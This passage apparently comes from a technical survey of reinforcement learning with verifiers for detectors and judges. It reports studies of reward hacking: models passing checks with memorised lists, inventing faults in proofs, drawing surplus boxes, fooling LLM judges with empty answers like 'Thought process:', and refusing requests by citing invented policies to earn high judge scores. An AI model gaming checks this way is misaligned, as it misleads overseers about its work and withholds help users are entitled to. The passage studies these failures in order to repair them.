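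Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that the usual comparison with supervised training gives reinforcement learning far more data. In their set-up, reinforcement learning had eight answers per problem and supervised training had one. When they gave supervised training about 138,000 answers, as many as reinforcement learning used, it generalized about as well. It did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the answers came from the model that reinforcement learning had produced and 10% came from a larger model. This mix can't replace reinforcement learning, because most of the answers come from a model trained with it.

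Some of the measured gap may also come from how the models formatted their answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing gets roughly 10%, Hou and colleagues' untrained model scored 9.2% and one supervised model scored 1.1%. Scores that low suggest that the scoring program often couldn't find an answer to mark.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalizes better for models that handle images, but proposes closing the gap by filtering the supervised data. Together, the replies give good reason to think that the training examples matter more than the algorithm. However, none of these comparisons tested detectors, and in Canale's security triage, a second pass of supervised training did better than GRPO on unseen attacks.

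### Wrong cue or wrong threshold?

A detector that fails on new cases may have learned the wrong cue, or it may rank the cases correctly but apply a bad threshold. Suppose two new fakes score 0.40 and 0.45 and two new real faces score 0.10 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.5 misses both fakes, but a threshold of 0.3 gets all four right. If the fakes instead score 0.10 and 0.90 and the real faces score 0.05 and 0.95, no threshold gets all four right, because the score mostly follows something other than whether the face is fake.

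The team can tell these apart by collecting labelled new cases, choosing a new threshold on half of them and testing it on the rest. Canale gives an example where a new threshold would be enough. A malware detector trained on three months of files still ranked files well over the following eleven months, with an AUC of at least 0.9986, but the threshold meant to give a 0.1% false alarm rate gave 0.62% in the worst month. The collapsed models in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments had a similar problem.

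On the unfamiliar toolchain, MalConv had an AUC of 0.958 but was useless at any false-alarm rate a security team would accept. AUC alone can therefore mislead, and the hit rate at an acceptable false-alarm rate is a better guide.

Poor ranking doesn't prove that the detector uses a particular shortcut, because the new fakes may be harder to recognize. Changing only the suspected cue gives stronger evidence. If cropping a real photograph to a square changes the verdict to "fake", shape is affecting the verdict. Lin and colleagues applied the same principle in their test with the old move names, scoring the model against what the shortcut predicted.

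### Training on cases that break the shortcut

The direct fix is to train on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as oblong fakes and square real faces. These cases work best early in training. Once the two-weight detector has learned the shape rule, it calls an oblong fake "fake" only 1.8% of the time, so in 86% of groups all eight answers are wrong and GRPO gets no signal. A short supervised stage on these photographs would avoid that.

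This repair requires knowing the shortcut or having a source of new and varied cases. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to produce the cases. The detector looks for claims in an answer that the source documents don't support. The second model, a generator that starts from the same base model as the detector, writes plausible but wrong answers to questions about documents. The detector judges each answer ten times, and the generator's reward is the share of those attempts in which the detector misses the hallucination. An answer caught three times earns 0.7. If the detector misses every time, the reward is 0, so the generator is rewarded for hallucinations that are hard but possible to detect.

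The researchers then freeze the generator and use GRPO to train the detector on a mix of the generator's hallucinations and answers that the base model wrote to be faithful to the documents. The detector receives a reward of 1 for a correct yes-or-no verdict. The researchers then train the generator against the improved detector and repeat the cycle.

After reinforcement learning on the human labels, a detector that writes out its reasoning had an average F1 of 70.1 on RAGTruth. Three rounds of self-play raised this to 72.9, 73.8 and then 74.3. Recall rose from 63.1% to 72.4% while precision fell from 79.6% to 77.2%, so part of the gain may come from the detector flagging text more readily. The largest improvement, from 72.2 to 81.4, was on texts written from structured data, although self-play had used only questions and answers. Still, a detector that gave no reasoning and had ordinary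 supervised training on the human labels had a higher average F1 of 78.9, which one round of self-play raised to 80.5.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the generator has to keep changing. They used a smaller model and a different benchmark, on which the detector scored 82.5 before self-play.

| Generator | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against the detector | 83.8 | 84.4 |
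| Unchanged | 83.3 | 73.6 |

A second round of training on the unchanged generator's output made the detector much worse. But stopping after one round would have given a score only about a point below the full method's, and the experiment doesn't show how much these figures vary between runs.

The weak point is the training labels, which mark everything the generator writes as a hallucination. The generator can therefore get a high reward by writing a true answer, which the detector will usually and correctly accept. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues reward the generator only if the known correct answer is missing from its text, or if the text names something found in neither the question nor the documents. They also penalize refusals and evasive answers. Nine of ten sampled answers contained a real hallucination with all the safeguards in place, compared with none of ten without the check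 for real hallucinations. However, even with all the safeguards, only 91 of 500 answers received a positive reward and remained usable for training.

Nine out of ten comes from a small sample, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Whenever a faithful answer is labeled as hallucinated, training rewards the detector for a false alarm. The method could also create a shortcut, because the generator writes all the hallucinated examples and the base model writes all the faithful ones, so any difference in their style would predict the label. The detector also improved on RAGTruth, where people marked the errors in texts from other models, which suggests that it learned more than style.

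## What does a detector learn when the reward checks only part of its answer?

The face detector that relied on shape earned its reward with correct verdicts. Besides a verdict, many detectors draw boxes, state a rule, list the faults in a proof or describe the evidence in a photograph. If the verifier doesn't check one of these parts, a detector can get it plainly wrong and still earn full reward. In the four cases below, the designers wanted the whole answer to be right but rewarded only part of it.

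When the verifier gives the whole answer a single score, GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so training also changes the parts the verifier didn't check. If doing an unchecked part badly doesn't affect the reward, the updates push that part in random directions and it stays roughly as it was, but if doing it badly raises the reward, that part gets steadily worse.

### Boxes for objects that aren't there

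Pinto and colleagues' first detector drew too many boxes because its reward mostly counted the objects found. *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with a reward based on mean average precision (mAP), a measure that normally penalizes surplus boxes. The model receives a photograph and a list of objects to find, a few of which aren't in the photograph. It should return a labelled box for each listed object that is present.

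The standard scoring program ignored any category that was missing from the photograph's annotations. If the list included dogs and the photograph had none, drawing ten boxes labelled "dog" did not lower the score. The model learned to draw boxes for everything on the list, often several times. When the model was trained without a drift penalty, its answers became much longer.

Within a category, wrong boxes ranked below the last correct one also don't lower average precision, because it depends on the precision at each point in the ranked list where the detector finds another object.

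Shen and colleagues multiplied the score by a length term:

reward = min(1, annotated objects / predicted boxes) × mAP

A model that draws 12 boxes for four objects now keeps only a third of its score. The table compares results for a three-billion-parameter model. The first three columns show results on COCO photographs, with all 80 COCO categories in every prompt, and the last column shows results on OVDEval, a harder benchmark.

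| Training | mAP | Precision | Recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| Supervised | 18.5 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 26.5 |
| mAP reward | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| mAP reward with length term | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

The plain mAP reward left the detector worse than the untrained model on every measure, including mAP itself, because the test counted the categories that the training reward had ignored. With the length term, the detector did better than supervised training on all four. (The paper's text gives its precision as 57.6%, although the tables give 67.3%.)

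The length term also makes the detector more cautious. Suppose a photograph contains four dogs and the detector has drawn four accurate boxes, the first three around dogs and the last around a cat. Its average precision is 0.75, and a fifth box could raise that but not lower it. With the length term, a fifth box raises the reward from 0.75 to 0.76 if it finds the missing dog and lowers it to 0.60 if it doesn't, so the box is worth drawing only if the detector is at least 94% sure. This fits the results for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. Training with the length term raised its precision from 57.3% to 74.0%, but its recall only from 47.6% to 48.7%. Shen and colleagues also attribute the smaller gains in recall to this caution.

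### Lists in place of rules

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked language models to solve puzzles by writing a small detector. Each puzzle describes some trains, with details such as the colours of their cars, and states which go east and which go west. The model has to find a short rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". An ordinary verifier applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it gives the right directions.

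Some models wrote "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east" and so on through the puzzle. Such a list passes the check, but it can't classify a new train.

Helff and colleagues detect these answers with a renaming test called *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing*. They rename every train and car, for example from "train0" to "t1", and keep the colours and other properties the same. Then they apply the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. The red-car rule still works because it doesn't use names, while the list fails because it refers to trains that no longer exist. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the ordinary check but fails after the renaming. The test requires only the answer, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

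Each model had one attempt at each of 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The first three columns of figures show the number of shortcuts, and the last shows the share of hard puzzles the model solved with a real rule. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini ran at three settings for how much it reasons before answering.

| Model | Basic and easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
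| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

More than 90% of the shortcuts came from the medium and hard puzzles, though GPT-5 nano alone produced about three-quarters of all the shortcuts. On the hard puzzles, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% under the ordinary check and GPT-5 about 50%, even though GPT-5 is the more capable model. Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to high on the hard puzzles led to 59 more shortcuts, but also to about 90 more real rules.

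Helff and colleagues link the shortcuts to RLVR because the eight models they classed as trained without it produced none. This comparison is suggestive at best, since they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR also produced no shortcuts. The third, OLMo-3.1, had the same kind of training for longer and produced 13.

Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment that trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model and changed only the verifier. With the ordinary verifier, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. Then the reward kept climbing while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. The other copy was rewarded only for answers that still worked after renaming, and its gap stayed close to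 zero. That was almost guaranteed, since its verifier gave no reward for a list. The first copy's result shows that a flawed check alone can produce the habit, although it comes from one run on one kind of puzzle.

Some of the lists looked like rules, for example "a train goes east if it has car 0_1, or car 1_1", and so on through the eastbound trains. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal the shortcut. But the prompt asked for a rule, so a model might use this form to follow the instructions. We can't tell from its answer alone which explanation is right.

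The renaming test catches only answers that depend on names. A model could describe each eastbound train by its full set of properties and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would pass the test even though it only lists the trains. Testing it on new trains would be more likely to reveal the problem.

### Invented faults in proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a detector of faults in mathematical proofs. It reads a problem and a proof, writes down any faults it finds and gives the proof a score. A complete and rigorous proof should get 1, a mostly sound one with small errors or gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. Mathematicians scored the training proofs, and the first reward was

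R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s′ is the detector's score and s is the mathematicians' score. R_format is 1 if the answer has the required form and 0 otherwise.

This reward checks only the score, not the faults the detector reports. If a proof deserves 0 because it divides by zero, a detector can give it 0, report a fault in a correct induction step and still receive full reward. Unlike surplus boxes, invented faults earn no more than real ones. Finding the real fault may help a little by making the right score more likely, but the reward doesn't penalize invented faults when the score is right.

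The DeepSeek team wanted to use the detector to train a model that writes proofs and corrects its own mistakes. If the detector reports a fault that doesn't exist, the model could rewrite a correct step and leave the real error in place.

The repair was a second checker, the *meta-verifier*. Mathematicians graded the detector's written analyses, and the team trained another model to predict those grades. It judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its grade, R_meta, became a third factor:

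R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Because the factors multiply, a correct score now earns no reward if the analysis supporting it gets a grade of 0. On proofs kept out of training, the average grade of the detector's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed just as accurate.

The meta-verifier assigned those grades, and the detector had been trained to earn high grades from it. The grades would therefore rise whether the detector's analyses became more accurate or only more convincing to the meta-verifier. Mathematicians could distinguish these cases by grading the analyses independently. Shao and colleagues report that expert judgments agreed well with the labels from a later automatic process, which combined many analyses of each proof with meta-verification. Mathematicians also marked the finished system's proofs and found that it had fully solved five of the six problems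 from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Both findings suggest that the method as a whole works, but neither shows whether the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 came from more accurate analyses.

The meta-verifier has the same weakness it was meant to fix. Its reward depends on matching the mathematicians' grade, so it too could give the right grade for an invented reason. The team argues that reviewing a reported fault is easier than finding one, which would make the meta-verifier more reliable than the verifier.

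Multiplying by R_meta may also raise the alarm threshold, as span F1 did for Su and colleagues' hallucination detector, because the detector has to identify real faults only when it calls a proof flawed. Suppose it can find a real fault in half of the flawed proofs. With just two scores and without GRPO's division, the same calculation shows that it should report a fault only when it is more than 67% confident that the proof is flawed. The steady accuracy suggests that the threshold did not shift much, although accuracy could also stay level if misses rose while false alarms fell.

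### How often a right verdict has a bad reason

Detectors with two possible verdicts often give the right one for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tests models that choose the better of two answers and write a critique, comparing each critique with one written by a person. Among correct choices, the critique was flawed 44% of the time for a seven-billion-parameter judge, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On mathematics problems, which are much harder to guess, right answers with wrong reasoning were extremely rare.

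*R-Align* (2026) calls the same failure "spurious correctness" and shows that its rate varies between judges. On one benchmark of human preferences, it was 59.0% for a judge with 32 billion parameters and 40.0% for one with 14 billion.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two sets of advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred the second set, mainly because the first exceeded the limit and never named the product. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second, citing its emojis, clear labels and a heading that claimed to respect the limit. It hadn't counted the characters, so a false heading could easily have misled it.

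To repair this, Wang and colleagues split the experts' comments into short lists of separate reasons and rewarded a judge for producing matching ones:

reward = agreement with the experts' reasons × correct choice

The second factor is 1 or 0. The first is higher when the judge finds more of the experts' reasons and ranks them higher in its list. When the judge was trained on the choice alone, it found a smaller share of the experts' reasons than before. The combined reward raised that share from 25% to 37%. Compared with training on the choice alone, the combined reward also improved the judge's choices by 3 percentage points on one benchmark and 7 on another.

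This is better evidence than DeepSeek's that rewarding reasons helps, because people set the standard and the verdicts improved too. The team still used a language model to match the two lists, but two quite different models gave nearly identical scores. A remaining weakness is that a valid reason gets no reward if the experts didn't mention it.

### Evidence in the photograph

Lists of human reasons are expensive, and some teams use a judge model without them. *Judge Before Answer* (2025) does this to train a detector that flags questions with false premises. Its reward includes a language model's assessment of whether the reasoning is coherent and supports the answer.

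Yu and Yu (2026), in *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing*, go further by having the judge look at the image. Their detector protects face-recognition systems against someone who holds up a printed photograph, plays a video or wears a mask. It describes the evidence and then gives a verdict. If the reward checked only the verdict, a detector would receive the full reward for correctly reporting an attack because of a reflection that isn't there. On a new camera, the same error could lead it to reject real people.

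The detector first had supervised training on 14,286 images with written reasoning. GRPO followed, with this reward:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.5 × verdict + 0.4 × judge

The judge, a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters, scores the reasoning from 1 to 5 on three criteria. Half of the total score depends on whether the stated evidence is in the image, a quarter on the logic and a quarter on specialist knowledge. The judge receives the correct label so that it assesses only the reasoning and doesn't penalize a correct verdict that differs from its own.

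Each score in the table is the average of two error rates, the share of attacks accepted and the share of real faces rejected. Lower is better, and a detector that always gave the same verdict would score 0.5. The detector was trained on images from the first collection but not the other two.

| Training | CelebA-Spoof (familiar) | LCC-FASD (new) | MSU-MFSD (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.033 | 0.288 | 0.431 |
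| GRPO without the judge | 0.033 | 0.270 | 0.429 |
| GRPO, judge weight 0.3 | 0.029 | 0.281 | 0.417 |
| GRPO, judge weight 0.4 | 0.035 | 0.273 | 0.409 |
| GRPO, judge weight 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.280 | 0.435 |

With the chosen weight of 0.4, the error fell from 0.288 to 0.273 on LCC-FASD and from 0.431 to 0.409 on MSU-MFSD, the two new collections. It rose slightly on familiar images, from 0.033 to 0.035. Yu and Yu conclude that the judge caused the improvement, but on LCC-FASD the detector trained without it did slightly better. The case for the judge therefore depends on MSU-MFSD, where three runs with different random seeds gave errors of 0.404, 0.409 and 0.427, and the only run without the judge gave 0.429. Several other settings with the judge did no better than 0.429, including one with a weaker drift penalty (0.432).

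The practical gain is also modest. An error of 0.409 is still close to 0.5, and an ordinary image classifier that gives no reasons scored 0.410 on the same collection.

The judge probably had more influence on training than its weight in the reward suggests. After supervised training, the detector made few mistakes on familiar images, so all eight answers to a training image usually had the right verdict. The verdict and format terms are then the same for every answer, and only the judge's marks separate them. Suppose half the answers get 4 out of 5 on every criterion, and the other half get the same marks except for a 5 on logic. Their rewards are 0.90 and 0.925. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns that small difference into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if half the verdicts had been wrong. The division amplifies any noise in the judge's marks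 in the same way.

### Empty answers that satisfy a judge

A judge model is another proxy, and detectors can learn to satisfy it without doing the task. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an extreme case when one of their training runs collapsed. The model was answering questions, and a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the known correct one. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge kept accepting them even though many consisted only of an opening phrase such as "Thought process:" or "Solution".

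The team then gave ten such empty answers to various judges. The table shows the percentage of times the judges accepted them as correct on a set of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | ":" | "Thought process:" | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 77.2 | 73.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49.2 | 67.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.7 | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 |
| o1 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
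| Claude 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The larger Qwen model was much easier to fool than the smaller one, so a bigger judge isn't a reliable defence. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority of several judgments, didn't reliably help either. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduced the problem substantially.

To fix this, the team trained a new judge, Master-RM. They took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, which usually only introduces the approach, and labelled it as a wrong answer. They trained the judge on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. Master-RM still agreed closely with human judgments on normal answers, but on a different set of questions, the 32-billion-parameter version accepted a single comma as a correct answer 5.1% of the time. The test phrases were also similar to the training examples, so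 the result doesn't show that the judge would resist a different trick.

Such tricks can be much more elaborate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then used the small judges to train models to follow general instructions. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, the trained models' scores from them kept rising while their scores from the large judge began to fall, which is the familiar pattern of reward hacking.

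When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the trained models also scored very well with the large judge. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that these models had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented policy that forbade it and add an assessment praising the refusal. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which neither the small judges nor the models had trained with. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in a creative-writing comparison judged by GPT-4.1. The judges' instructions already included a rule against manipulative answers.

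Although these models were writing answers rather than detecting anything, the result is directly relevant to DeepSeek's figure of 0.96. If training can find an answer that fools one judge, that answer may also fool a similar judge, so agreement between the two doesn't prove much. How far the effect of a false reward spreads also depends on how often the model produces the answers that earn it.

### Stated reasons and actual reasons

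Even a judge that never makes a mistake can check only that the evidence exists, not that the detector used it to reach its verdict. In the earlier set of faces, every fake was square and also had small faults. A detector could decide by shape, then look for a fault and write "the earrings don't match". Yu and Yu's reward would give this answer full marks, because the fault is really there and the verdict is right.

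Rewarding true evidence may still help, because the detector writes its reasons before its verdict and the verdict can therefore depend on them. Learning to look for real faults also gives the detector a better basis for its verdict than shape. But there is no guarantee that it will use the reasons it writes.

In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) tested a model that appears to examine evidence but largely ignores it. The model draws a box around the object described in a sentence, receives the image back with the box in red, comments on the box and then draws a better one. They secretly changed the red box and measured the overlap between the model's next box and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match.

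| Red box in the image | Overlap after supervised training | Overlap after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| The correct one | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| A wrong one | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Showing the model the correct box barely improved its answers. Showing it a wrong box made them worse, but the model didn't move its own box towards the wrong one. So although its comments read like an inspection of the red box, what the box showed had little effect on the answer. The model's first coordinates were still in the text and probably had more influence. The experiment used one fairly small model, which was rewarded only for the final box and the format. Rewarding accurate comments might have made it use the image more. A similar test of Yu and Yu's detector would be to remove the evidence it cites from a photograph and check whether its verdict changes.

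### When extra terms interfere

Each of the four repairs added to the reward, which can make training less stable. Tripathy and Krishnan first tried a reward with six components, including improvement, efficiency and a penalty for getting worse, and 15 adjustable parameters. The components partly cancelled each other, and training with GRPO was unstable. They replaced this reward with the overlap of the final box plus 0.1 times the share of correctly formatted boxes, and training became stable. They mention this only in passing, as an observation from early experiments, so it is weak evidence about how many terms are too many.

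*GDPO* (2026) identifies a more specific cause. Adding rewards before GRPO's division discards information. Suppose two checks each pay 1 and a group contains two answers. If one answer passes both checks and the other passes neither, the totals are 2 and 0, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If the better answer passes only one check, the totals are 1 and 0, but the advantages are still +1 and −1. The paper proposes normalizing each reward separately and then adding the results, which gives +2 and −2 in the first case and +1 and −1 in the second. In one experiment with ordinary GRPO, the reward for correct answers began to fall after about 400 steps.

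*Two is better than one* (2026) compares the two methods on a small language model. With separate normalization, accuracy on school mathematics problems peaked at 73.0% and stayed close to that. When the trainer added the rewards before normalizing, accuracy peaked early and drifted down. The paper attributes this to the reward with the greater spread dominating the sum. For the same reason, Yu and Yu's weights of 0.5 and 0.4 are weak evidence of which term guided the training. Separate normalization also has a risk, because it gives a reward that hardly varies the same spread as one that varies a lot.

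## When do errors in the reward take over training?

A verifier's errors are *random* if every answer has the same chance of being scored wrongly, independently on each attempt. If a fault in the face team's program flips one reward in ten at random, the detector can't earn more by changing how it answers to exploit the fault. Errors are *systematic* if they depend on the answer or the input, so that the same wrong answer earns the reward every time. If the program only searches for the word "fake", as in the earlier example, the detector can learn a wrong answer that passes on every fake photograph.

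### Random errors shrink the signal

Let ρ₀ be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and ρ₁ the probability that it rejects a right one. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ₁ on average and a wrong one earns ρ₀. The difference between them is

J = (1 − ρ₁) − ρ₀ = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁

With a perfect verifier, J is 1. With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1, so J is 0.7. The baseline removes the reward that right and wrong answers share, so the average update points the same way as with a perfect verifier but is 70% as large. At J = 0 the reward contains no information about correctness, and below 0 it favours wrong answers.

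GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so reward errors shrink its updates more on hard inputs. If the detector is right half the time, the average update in large groups still shrinks to about 70% of its size without errors. If the detector is right 1% of the time, the update shrinks to about 23%, because wrong answers make up 93% of the accepted ones and their rewards widen the spread.

Random errors can also move a detector's alarm threshold if they affect one class more than the other. Suppose 30% of the fake faces are labeled "real" and all the real faces are labeled correctly. A face that is fake with probability p is then labeled "fake" with probability 0.7p. The detector gets more reward by reporting the face only if 0.7p is above 0.5, so the threshold rises from 50% to 71%. If half the fake faces were mislabeled, the detector would get the most reward by never reporting a face.

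*Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, gives error rates for two real verifiers of mathematics answers. A program that compares the final answer with a reference rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50.

The experiments in the survey mostly agree with the formula. In one, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, and to 75.9% with clean rewards. It learned nothing when the rewards for half the questions were reversed. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. The kind of error also matters. In a code-generation experiment with J at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections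 and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

In another experiment in the survey, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of answer groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing just 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that a group of eight wrong answers normally produces no update, but if one of them wrongly gets a reward of 1, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65.

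### Correcting for known error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. The *backward correction* replaces each reward R with

(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With the rates above, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.14. A right answer is accepted 80% of the time, so its reward averages 1, while a wrong one is accepted 10% of the time and averages 0. These averages equal the rewards that a perfect verifier would give.

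This correction needs both error rates and amplifies noise when J is small. The *forward correction* needs only ρ₁. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ₁ and rejected answers a weight of ρ₁ − 1, here +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then 0 for a right answer and −0.7 for a wrong one. Pushing wrong answers down has the same average effect as pushing right answers up, because the answers' probabilities add up to 1.

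Both corrections only shift and rescale the two possible rewards, so ordinary GRPO would cancel them. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the corrected numbers directly to the updates.

The forward correction was tested on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker that sometimes rejected correct answers. A small language model rechecked a random tenth of the rejected answers, and the share it overturned was used to estimate ρ₁. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks.

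| Model | Before training | Rule-based reward | Language model as judge | Rechecking only | Rechecking and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain rule-based reward. With eight attempts per problem, it did better than the plain reward for two models and slightly worse for the other two.

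These gains probably don't come from knowing the error rate. The forward weights are the reward minus a constant, 1 − ρ₁, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a constant doesn't change the average direction of the update. Their method also drops the division by the spread and produces updates from unanimous groups, which GRPO ignores, and either change could help. The results hardly changed when they deliberately gave the method wrong values of ρ₁, from 0.1 to 0.3, which also suggests that the exact rate matters little. A run with uncorrected rewards and some other fixed baseline would help settle this.

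In some runs, uncorrected noise did more damage than the formula predicts. In one test, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of right answers in one format and 45% in another. J was positive for both formats, but training lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. The corrected runs reached 31.2% and 31.9%. In another test, noisy training lowered a Llama model's accuracy on grade-school science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%. A smaller signal can explain slow learning but not a loss of accuracy, so something else in the training must have become unstable.

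### Errors that the model can repeat

Longer training averages out random errors but gives the model more time to find systematic ones. *Checking the Checkers* describes controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which the verifier wrongly accepted any answer that contained a particular trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for error-free rewards. When it was the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this kind of damage.

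The damage depended on how often the starting model already produced the trigger, multiplied by how much extra reward the trigger earned. A trigger that the model never writes can't earn any reward. A trigger that works half the time earns a wrong answer 0.5 on average, so a model that is right more than half the time would lose reward by relying on it.

### How accepted errors grow

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives when errors that the verifier accepts grow as a share of the rewarded answers. It divides answers into correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, with probabilities p_G, p_H and p_N. For a fake-face detector that also describes its evidence, these could be a right verdict that cites a real fault, a right verdict that cites an invented fault, and a wrong verdict. The paper assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. The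 expected reward is then p_G + p_H, so a model that is correct 60% of the time with no accepted errors earns the same as one that is correct 10% of the time and gives accepted errors 50% of the time.

The simplest case has one input and one answer of each kind, each with its own adjustable score. The model's probabilities depend only on these scores. The reward gradient raises the score of an accepted answer at a rate equal to its probability times (1 − p_G − p_H), because a more common answer comes up more often and so gets more upward pushes. The scores of the two accepted answers therefore move apart, and the logarithm of the ratio p_H/p_G changes at the rate

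(p_H − p_G)(1 − p_H − p_G)

The second factor is the probability of a rejected answer, so it is never negative. The ratio of the accepted error to the correct answer rises only if the error is already more common. It stays the same if the two are equally common, and falls if the correct answer is more common.

The table follows a model that starts with 10% correct answers and 30% accepted errors.

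| Expected reward | Correct | Accepted error | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (start) | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 0.70 | 12.5% | 57.5% | 30% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 4% | 95% | 1% |

At first, both accepted answers gain probability from the rejected one, so the model becomes slightly more accurate. Once the model rarely gives the rejected answer, the accepted wrong answer can gain probability mainly from the correct one. The reward rises throughout. If the starting probabilities of the two accepted answers were swapped, the model would end up correct 95% of the time. In large groups, GRPO's division would multiply every score's update by the same number, so the probabilities would change faster but follow the same path.

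### Hack bias and leakage

In a real model, the answers share internal numbers, so making one more likely also changes the others. For each group of answers, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, meaning the change in the internal numbers that would raise it fastest. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer and q the share of accepted answers that are errors. Moya and colleagues prove that the logarithm of p_H/p_G changes at the rate

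p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|²]

The second term in the brackets is the *hack bias*, which is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common.

The first term, the *leakage*, measures how learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones changes the likelihood of accepted errors relative to correct answers. It is positive if this learning favours accepted errors and negative if it favours correct answers. The evidence-writing detector would have positive leakage if learning to answer "fake" mostly taught it a stock phrase about mismatched earrings. The share of accepted errors grows when the two terms add up to more than zero.

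In the three-answer case, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the errors' share grows when q is above one half, a threshold specific to this case. Moya and colleagues also ran a simulation with eight inputs, 16 answers of each kind per input and four shared numbers. It started with two-thirds of answers accepted and used exact gradients, so there was no sampling noise.

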